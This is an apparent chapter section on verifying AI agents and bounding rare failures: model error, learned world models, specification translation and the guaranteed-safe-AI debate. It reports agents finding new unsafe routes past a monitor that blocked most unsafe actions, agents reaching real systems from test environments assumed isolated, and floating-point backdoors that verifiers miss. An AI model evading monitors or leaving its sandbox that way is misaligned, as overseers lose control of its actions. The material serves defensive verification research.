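In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) construct their own prompt distribution. Their method, RARETRAP, draws 200 random numbers and converts them into 40 points in the space where a small "surrogate" language model represents its tokens. It replaces each point with the nearest token and sends the resulting text to the model under test. The method does nothing to ensure that this text is a sensible request.

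RARETRAP measures two kinds of wasteful behaviour that a program can detect without a judge, responses of at least 20,000 tokens and extreme repetition. To reach rare cases, it uses a form of importance splitting. At each level it tests 1,000 prompts, keeps the worst tenth and varies the random numbers that produced them to find prompts at least as bad for the next level. After m levels, the estimated probability of reaching the target is 0.1^(m−1) times the share of the last 1,000 prompts that reach it.

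For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the levels were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 tokens. About a third of the last set reached 20,000 tokens, which gives an estimated probability of 0.1³ × 0.335, or 3.35 × 10⁻⁴, after 3,700 evaluations. On average, 3,700 plain samples would contain about one such response. The estimate for GPT-5.4 was 0.013. The open models gave a fixed response to each prompt, but these two commercial models sampled their responses, so their estimates reflect randomness in both prompts and responses.

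The choice of surrogate can affect the result as much as the choice of model under test. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B exceeded 20,000 tokens with probability 0.545 when it served as its own surrogate and 0.0093 when the surrogate was Qwen3-0.6B. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as reference values for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. In the four cases where they compared RARETRAP with plain sampling, its average over five runs lay within the 95% interval. They make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events, and their smallest published estimates are around 2 × 10⁻⁴, or about 200 times one in a million.

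### Guarantees over whole plans

| Work | What it measures | Kind of result | How it recognises the event | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | Event in the response to one prompt | Exact for the cut tree, lower bound for the model | Scoring program | Up to 10 tokens |
| Wang and Wei | Probability of staying safe | Confidence bound, given enough recordings | Facts chosen by an expert | Multi-step executions |
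| Wu and Hilton | One token over artificial prompts | Statistical estimate | Exact match | One token |
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful response to one prompt | Statistical estimate | Language-model judge | One response |
| Jones and colleagues | Highest and total risk over many prompts | Extrapolation | Mostly exact text or keyword | One response |
| Williams and colleagues | Misbehaviour in real use | Statistical estimate, extrapolated to the next model | Language-model judge | One response, with simulated tools for coding |
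| Eshra and colleagues | Wasteful response over constructed prompts | Statistical estimate | Length or repetition | One response |

None of these results proves that an agent will complete a whole task safely, or that it has only a tiny probability of failing to do so. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) systematically reviewed 38 studies published between 2022 and 2026. They found no system that gives a formally grounded safety guarantee for an agent's whole plan, the full sequence of actions for a task. One obstacle is faulty translation of requirements into formal language. Monitoring during execution was the most mature approach, but its guarantees covered only single steps or short horizons.

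Blocking unsafe actions doesn't necessarily lead to a safe result. In one study that Dantas and colleagues discuss, a monitor blocked 94% of the unsafe actions of agents that used tools to carry out transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. Such a monitor would do well if the property being checked only limited unsafe actions. A property that detects the problem has to cover the whole execution and require the agent to finish the task, like the "until" formula for the taxi.

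There is little evidence for these findings. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of their nine main claims the lowest of the standard certainty ratings because each rests on one or two studies in a narrow field. The result about blocked actions comes from a single unreplicated study. Their main figure for monitoring, a 65.37% reduction in unsafe actions by a household agent, is the same as ProbGuard's.

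## From the verified model to the deployed system

A verified failure probability applies to a model of the environment, and when failures are rare, a small error in the model can change that probability by a large factor. Suppose the real version of the three-state chain has a direct step from "normal" to "bad" with probability 10⁻⁵, and the modeller left it out. For every million steps in "normal", the real chain enters "bad" about eleven times, once through "strained" and ten times directly. The long-run share of bad steps is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, eleven times the verified figure. The omission changes the share of steps in "strained" by only about one part in 100,000, so comparing everyday behaviour with the model would probably not reveal it.

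### How errors add up over k steps

Let ε be the largest amount by which the model misstates the probability of any set of next states, from any state. One can pair the random choices of the model and the real system so that, while both are in the same state, they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε. They then stay together for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^k. The probability of any event within those steps therefore differs between the two by at most

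1 − (1 − ε)^k ≤ kε

For the three-state chain, the verified probability of a bad event within 1,000 steps is 0.0009975. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the possible error is 0.001, about as large as the verified figure. The real probability could therefore be from 0 to about 0.002, and a direct step from "normal" to "bad" with probability 10⁻⁶ would bring the real probability close to the upper end. The warehouse robots have a limit of 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ per trip of 1,200 steps, so ε would have to be below about 6 × 10⁻¹² just to keep the possible error under the limit.

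The effect of an error also depends on where it is in the model. If both rare moves in the three-state chain are 10% more likely than in the model, failures become 21% more frequent, because 1.1² = 1.21. Few safety arguments depend on a margin that small. A route to failure that is missing from the model is usually worse, because it adds its whole probability to the total chance of failure.

### Transition probabilities learned from data

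Modellers often estimate transition probabilities from logs or simulations, which may not match real use, as OpenAI's forecast for "calculator hacking" showed.

One remedy is to replace each probability with a range. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe uncertain, or robust, Markov models, which represent what the modeller doesn't know about the probabilities. One kind is the interval MDP. Bacci and Parker used interval MDPs to group states, but here an interval is wider when there is less data. Robust MDPs also allow sets of distributions with other shapes.

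The model checker again assumes the worst case at every step. It first assigns each possible next state the lower limit of its probability interval, then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous next states, up to their upper limits. Because the worst case can differ between visits to the same state, the bound also covers probabilities that drift over time within their intervals.

Suppose a log of the three-state chain covers a million steps from "normal". It contains 1,000 moves to "strained", one of which led on to "bad", and no direct moves from "normal" to "bad". These upper limits hold jointly with 95% confidence:

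| Move | Seen in the log | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| normal to strained | 1,000 in 1,000,000 | 0.00107 |
| strained to bad | 1 in 1,000 | 0.006 |
| normal to bad | 0 in 1,000,000 | 0.0000041 |

Each step in "normal" then contributes at most 0.00107 × 0.006 + 0.0000041, or about 10⁻⁵, so the bound over 1,000 steps is about 0.01. If there is no direct route, this bound is ten times the true value. A hundred times as much data would lower it to about 0.0013, which is still too high to prove that the system meets the limit of 0.001.

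Nearly 40% of the first bound comes from a move that nobody has observed. Setting the upper limit of every unobserved move to zero would make the result look much better, but only by assuming that those moves are impossible, which is the mistake in the example with the direct step.

### Sensor errors

A policy acts on what its sensors deliver, which can differ from the true state. If Z(o | s) is the probability of observation o in state s, the induced chain becomes

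P_π(s, s′) = Σ_o Z(o | s) · Σ_a π(a | o) · P(s, a, s′)

For a fixed policy this is still an ordinary Markov chain, so the usual algorithms apply. Finding the best policy would require a partially observable MDP, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues recommend for systems with unreliable sensors.

The formula treats sensor errors at different steps as independent, given the state. Suppose a robot's camera misses a person in one frame in 10,000, and a collision requires three misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability that three in a row start at a given frame is 10⁻¹². If low sun causes all the misses, in runs of three frames, the probability that a run starts at a given frame is about 3 × 10⁻⁵, some 30 million times higher. Adding the sun's position to the state would let the model represent these errors with a common cause.

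The step-wise checks that Marzari and colleagues survey do not require error probabilities, but they cover only readings within a chosen margin. They do not cover a reading that leaves out the person altogether.

### Missing states and hidden variables

Two taxi networks failed when Gross added a third job. They had passed the earlier check because the first model had no states in which they could fail.

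Models built from recordings have the same weakness. Le and colleagues give the example of a policy that recommends insulin doses. If the recordings include no meals after exercise, the model won't include any either, although the risk of low blood sugar is higher then. The paper's statistical guarantee for finding violations assumes that the model covers everything the agent can reach, and a finite set of recordings cannot establish that.

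In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) describes a similar problem with a delivery robot that has trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor. The robot then finds a shortcut that its learned model predicts is safe, but forklifts use the shortcut and the robot has never seen them there. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark such a route as uncertified.

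A modeller can apply this idea by adding a state called "unknown" and counting it as a failure. Every state gets a small probability of moving there, with an upper limit taken from the logs. By the rule of three, three million independent steps without a move outside the model give a limit of 10⁻⁶ per step. Over 1,000 steps, this adds at most 0.001 to the verified failure probability, as an allowance for what the modeller left out.

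Transitions missing from the model can also take an agent outside its environment. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents reached real systems from test environments that their developers had assumed were isolated.

### Shifted inputs and deliberate attacks

Even if every transition in the model is correct, a policy can meet hard situations more often than the model predicts. In the earlier example, 1% of starts were hard, with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. If their share rises to 10% and the policy stays the same, the overall failure rate rises from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

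If no situation is more than c times as frequent in deployment as in the model, the failure rate rises at most c-fold. This bound does not cover situations that have probability zero in the model.

Attackers don't choose their inputs at random, so no fixed distribution can represent them. Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain that security models usually leave the attacker's actions open as choices in an MDP, and the checker looks for the most harmful sequence. One early study used this method to generate attacks on the interface that handles bank PINs and found unexpected sequences of calls that help an attacker work out a PIN. If the defender also adapts, the right model is a stochastic game, in which both sides make choices.

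For a learned policy, this means checking that the failure probability stays below the limit whatever the attacker does. The worst-case probability can be far higher than the average. In the example, an attacker who can pick the starting state can make the failure probability at least 10⁻⁴, and if a single input makes the policy certain to fail, the worst-case probability is 1. The model also has to include the actions available to the attacker, and real attackers may find others.

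### Updates to the policy

A network needs a new check after any edit, as the repairs to Gross's taxi network showed, but the kε bound limits how much a small update can change the result. If the new policy's action probabilities differ from the old ones by at most ε in every state, the probability of failing within k steps changes by at most kε. Suppose an update raises the probability of a ruinous action in "strained" from 0.001 to 0.002. The two policies then agree in at least 99.9% of decisions, but the new one fails twice as often. If a policy picks one action per state, changing a single choice makes ε equal to 1, so the bound is useless and the checker has to build a new chain.

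Delgrange discusses a more selective approach called safe policy improvement. The method keeps a set of environment models consistent with the data and accepts an update only if the new policy performs at least as well as a baseline in every model. It works for small problems whose states can be listed in a table, but Delgrange notes that it needs a lot of data and does not scale to general state spaces.

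### Arithmetic in the running network

Most proofs about neural networks concern a function with real-valued weights, whereas the deployed network uses floating-point numbers. This problem is separate from rounding inside a model checker, because even an exact verifier would analyse a different function from the one that runs.

The result of a floating-point sum depends on its precision and on the order of the terms. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, while double precision gives 1. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors often add numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software library or the number of inputs they process together, and the order can vary between runs.

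Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built sums like these into networks that recognise handwritten digits, as triggers for a backdoor that causes wrong answers. Accuracy was 98.11% with the backdoor inactive and 0.11% with it active. For one of the networks, running on a graphics processor, processing one image at a time instead of ten was enough to activate the backdoor.

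In tests of eight verifiers in ten configurations, every configuration missed both the backdoor that responds to precision and the hardest of the three that respond to the order of operations. The latter never activated in the eight environments tested, although a permissible order of operations would activate it. The verifiers' proofs were correct for the real-valued function but did not hold for every way of running the network.

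An attacker has to build such a trigger on purpose. In an ordinary network, rounding differences are normally tiny and change the chosen action only when two actions have almost the same score. Rounding is probably one of the smaller gaps for accidental failures, but it matters a lot to anyone who receives a network and a proof from an untrusted supplier.

Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds remain valid for a deployed system that always performs the same operations in the same order, provided the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. For systems whose order varies, they know of no practical method and suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. The mismatch between verified and deployed arithmetic is easy to avoid in exact checking of finite models, because COOL-MC's procedure already runs the network in every reachable state. If those runs use the deployed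 software, hardware and batch size, and the results are repeatable, the chain contains the actions the agent will take.

### Bounds for learned world models

Sometimes nobody can write the environment model by hand, and a program has to learn it. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez developed bounds on how much a result for such a model can differ from the result for the real environment. Their method learns an encoder φ, which maps each real state s to one of a finite number of latent states, and a function P̄, which gives the probability of each next latent state. A model checker can analyse the policy in this small latent model.

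There are two ways to predict the next latent state. One can take a step in the real environment and encode the result, or encode the current state and take a step in the latent model. The transition loss L is the average difference between the two predictions:

L = E[ D( φP(· | s, a), P̄(· | φ(s), a) ) ]

Here φP is the distribution of the real next state after encoding, and D is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of latent states. The average is over the states and actions the policy encounters in the long run.

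The bound applies to discounted properties, in which a failure t steps ahead counts only γ^t, for some γ slightly below 1. Let Δ be the average difference between the discounted failure probabilities in the real environment and in the latent model. One step adds at most γL to the difference, and the difference at the next state carries over with weight γ. Therefore Δ ≤ γL + γΔ, which gives

Δ ≤ γL / (1 − γ)

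This is much like the kε bound, with 1/(1 − γ) in place of the number of steps. An important advantage is that one can estimate L from samples without knowing the real transition probabilities.

For rare failures, however, the bound is hard to use. With γ = 0.999, it is 999 times L, so supporting a claim of one in a million would require an L of about 10⁻⁹. Estimating L that precisely with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ steps. L is also an average, so a state that the policy enters once in a million steps can have an error a million times as large as L, and rare failures tend to pass through such states.

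Delgrange acknowledges in the 2026 paper that current estimates of the error are conservative and often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored environment. When the policy changes, it may visit different states, and the old estimate no longer applies. He proposes updating the estimate for each region while the agent operates and relying on the model only where the estimated error is small. This is a research agenda, and he presents no experiments showing that it works.

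### Faulty properties

A valid proof can also prove the wrong property. People usually state requirements in ordinary language, and someone has to translate them into a formula. Language models can now do part of this work, and the best evidence on their accuracy comes from translation into PDDL, a formal language for describing the objects, starting state and goal of a planning problem.

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether translations into PDDL keep their meaning. Its program turns each translation into a graph, adds the facts that the goal implies and checks whether some renaming of the objects makes the graph match a reference. A planner could solve the problem described in 94.4% of GPT-4o's translations, but only 24.8% described the right problem. A Gemma 2 model with extra training on the task did best, at 34.2%. Many errors were formal, such as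 adding object types that the problem did not use.

The 2026 survey by Dantas and colleagues still cites this range as evidence that specification is the main bottleneck for safe language-model agents. More recent models do much better. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested such models on about 60 *Planetarium* problems and let them revise their answers after automatic checks. GPT-5.5 got the meaning right in 93% to 98% of cases, and Opus 4.7 in all of them.

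On problems with durations and numerical quantities, which are closer to safety requirements, only 7% to 25% of the same two models' translations matched the reference, yet 93% to 100% passed every automatic check, including a review by another language model. Some mismatches are harmless, because the comparison is strict and a problem can have several valid encodings. But the reviewing model was unreliable. In a manual audit of 24 translations, most likely from the older GPT-4.1-mini experiments, it agreed with the human verdict on only 13 and accepted three of the seven unfaithful ones.

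Some requirements cannot be expressed in the available vocabulary. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models from 2025 on 90 goals, including 45 of this kind. The models handled 92% to 96% of all goals correctly, but each produced a formula for two to four of the 45 inexpressible goals. A user who sees only the formula would not know that part of the requirement was missing. None of these studies covers limits on failure probabilities, so they are only indirect evidence about PCTL.

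A small mistake in a formula can make the verification result look much better than it should. In the three-state chain, P=? [ F≤1000 (bad ∧ strained) ] returns 0 because no state has both labels. One precaution is to write down several good and bad executions before translating the requirement, then confirm that the formula separates them. Another is to introduce a fault into the model deliberately and check that the result changes. If the chain is altered so that "strained" always leads to "bad", the probability of a bad event within 1,000 steps should rise from 0.001 to about 0.63, but the faulty formula would still return 0.

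### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending this kind of verification to very capable AI systems. Their approach uses a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee can be a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, so the approach does not require proof that failure is impossible.

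In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that artificial general intelligence without at least a quantitative safety bound should be illegal, much as it is illegal to sell a drug without one. As evidence that proofs are feasible, he describes a project that extracts the algorithm a network has learned, rewrites it as a Python program and proves the program correct. His example, which he calls a toy, is a program that adds numbers.

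Critics object that a proof covers symbols, not the physical world. Engineers can prove that a spacecraft's onboard software follows its design, but the proof does not cover a torn parachute or a broken transistor. Self-driving cars do not come with proofs that they will never crash, even though their task is much narrower than a general-purpose agent's. For the most feared dangers, such as engineered viruses, a precise world model would have to predict what a new organism does inside a human body.

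Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, describing the necessary knowledge as far beyond the state of the art. He supports using AI to write formally verified software but does not see it as a substitute for work on AI safety, partly because he thinks developers who restricted themselves to such software could not compete with generally capable AI.

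Supporters reply that the world model needs only as much detail as the specification requires. Where knowledge is lacking, the model can include more possible effects than actually exist. Supporters also expect AI to make mathematics take much less work, and they argue that ordinary tests are inadequate against attackers who may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs.

The central question is whether a model can allow for everything that might happen in deployment and still be precise enough to prove anything useful. This seems achievable for a warehouse robot, because the model can let people walk in any direction at any speed up to a maximum, and the proof can rely on the robot's braking distance. For an agent that sends emails, the model has to allow for every possible reply and everything the recipients might do afterwards, so the upper bound on the probability of harm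 would probably be close to 1.

Better AI could make proofs much faster to find and check, but someone would still have to show that the model's error ε is small, which requires measuring the world. The programme is therefore most convincing for systems with a narrow task and physical limits on what they can do. Its supporters have not yet produced a world model that would give a useful bound for open-ended agents.

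### Assumptions to list and monitor

A verification report should state every assumption that connects the model to the deployed system, along with an observation that would show the assumption to be false.

| Assumption | What to monitor | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Transition probabilities lie within stated ranges | Counts of each move | A count that the range makes very unlikely |
| Sensor errors have a stated frequency and duration | Agreement with a second, different sensor | More frequent or longer disagreements |
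| The model includes every state and transition | All moves in operation | Any move with probability zero in the model |
| Inputs resemble those in the model | Share of each type of input | A type that exceeds its permitted share |
| Attackers can take only the listed actions | Access logs and planned attacks by testers | Any action not on the list |
| The environment is isolated | Network traffic, recorded from outside | Any connection not in the model |
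| The policy is the verified one | A digital fingerprint of the weights and settings | Any change |
| The arithmetic matches the verified network | Logged inputs, run again on the verified version | A different action |
| The property captures what people care about | Accident reports and complaints | Harm in an execution that satisfies the property |

The monitor can check the fingerprint and network traffic continuously, and a single deviation invalidates the result. Checking the probabilities takes longer. The three-state model predicts about 999 visits to "strained" in a million steps, and chance alone rarely raises that number above 1,100. A count of 1,300 would be strong evidence that the model is wrong, long before the number of failures could show it.

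The size of the fleet determines which missing transitions a monitor can find. The 500 warehouse robots take up to 18 million steps a day. At that rate, a direct step to "bad" with a probability of 10⁻⁵ would occur about 180 times on the first day, but one with a probability of 10⁻¹² would take about 150 years to appear on average. Monitoring therefore cannot confirm the 6 × 10⁻¹² accuracy that the robots' limit requires. That accuracy has to be supported by something other than counting, such as a physical barrier that makes the transition impossible.

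When a monitor finds a violated assumption, the agent needs a safe response. Le and colleagues use a shield that switches to a fallback policy when the estimated risk exceeds a threshold. The agent's behaviour then depends on both policies and on the rule for switching between them, so the model checker has to analyse all three together. The fallback also has to be safe in the situations that trigger it, which the original model may have left out.

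Logs should record the state at every step. In the three-state model, "bad" can only follow "strained". If the log shows one transition directly from "normal" to "bad", the model is wrong, even if the total number of failures is within the limit.
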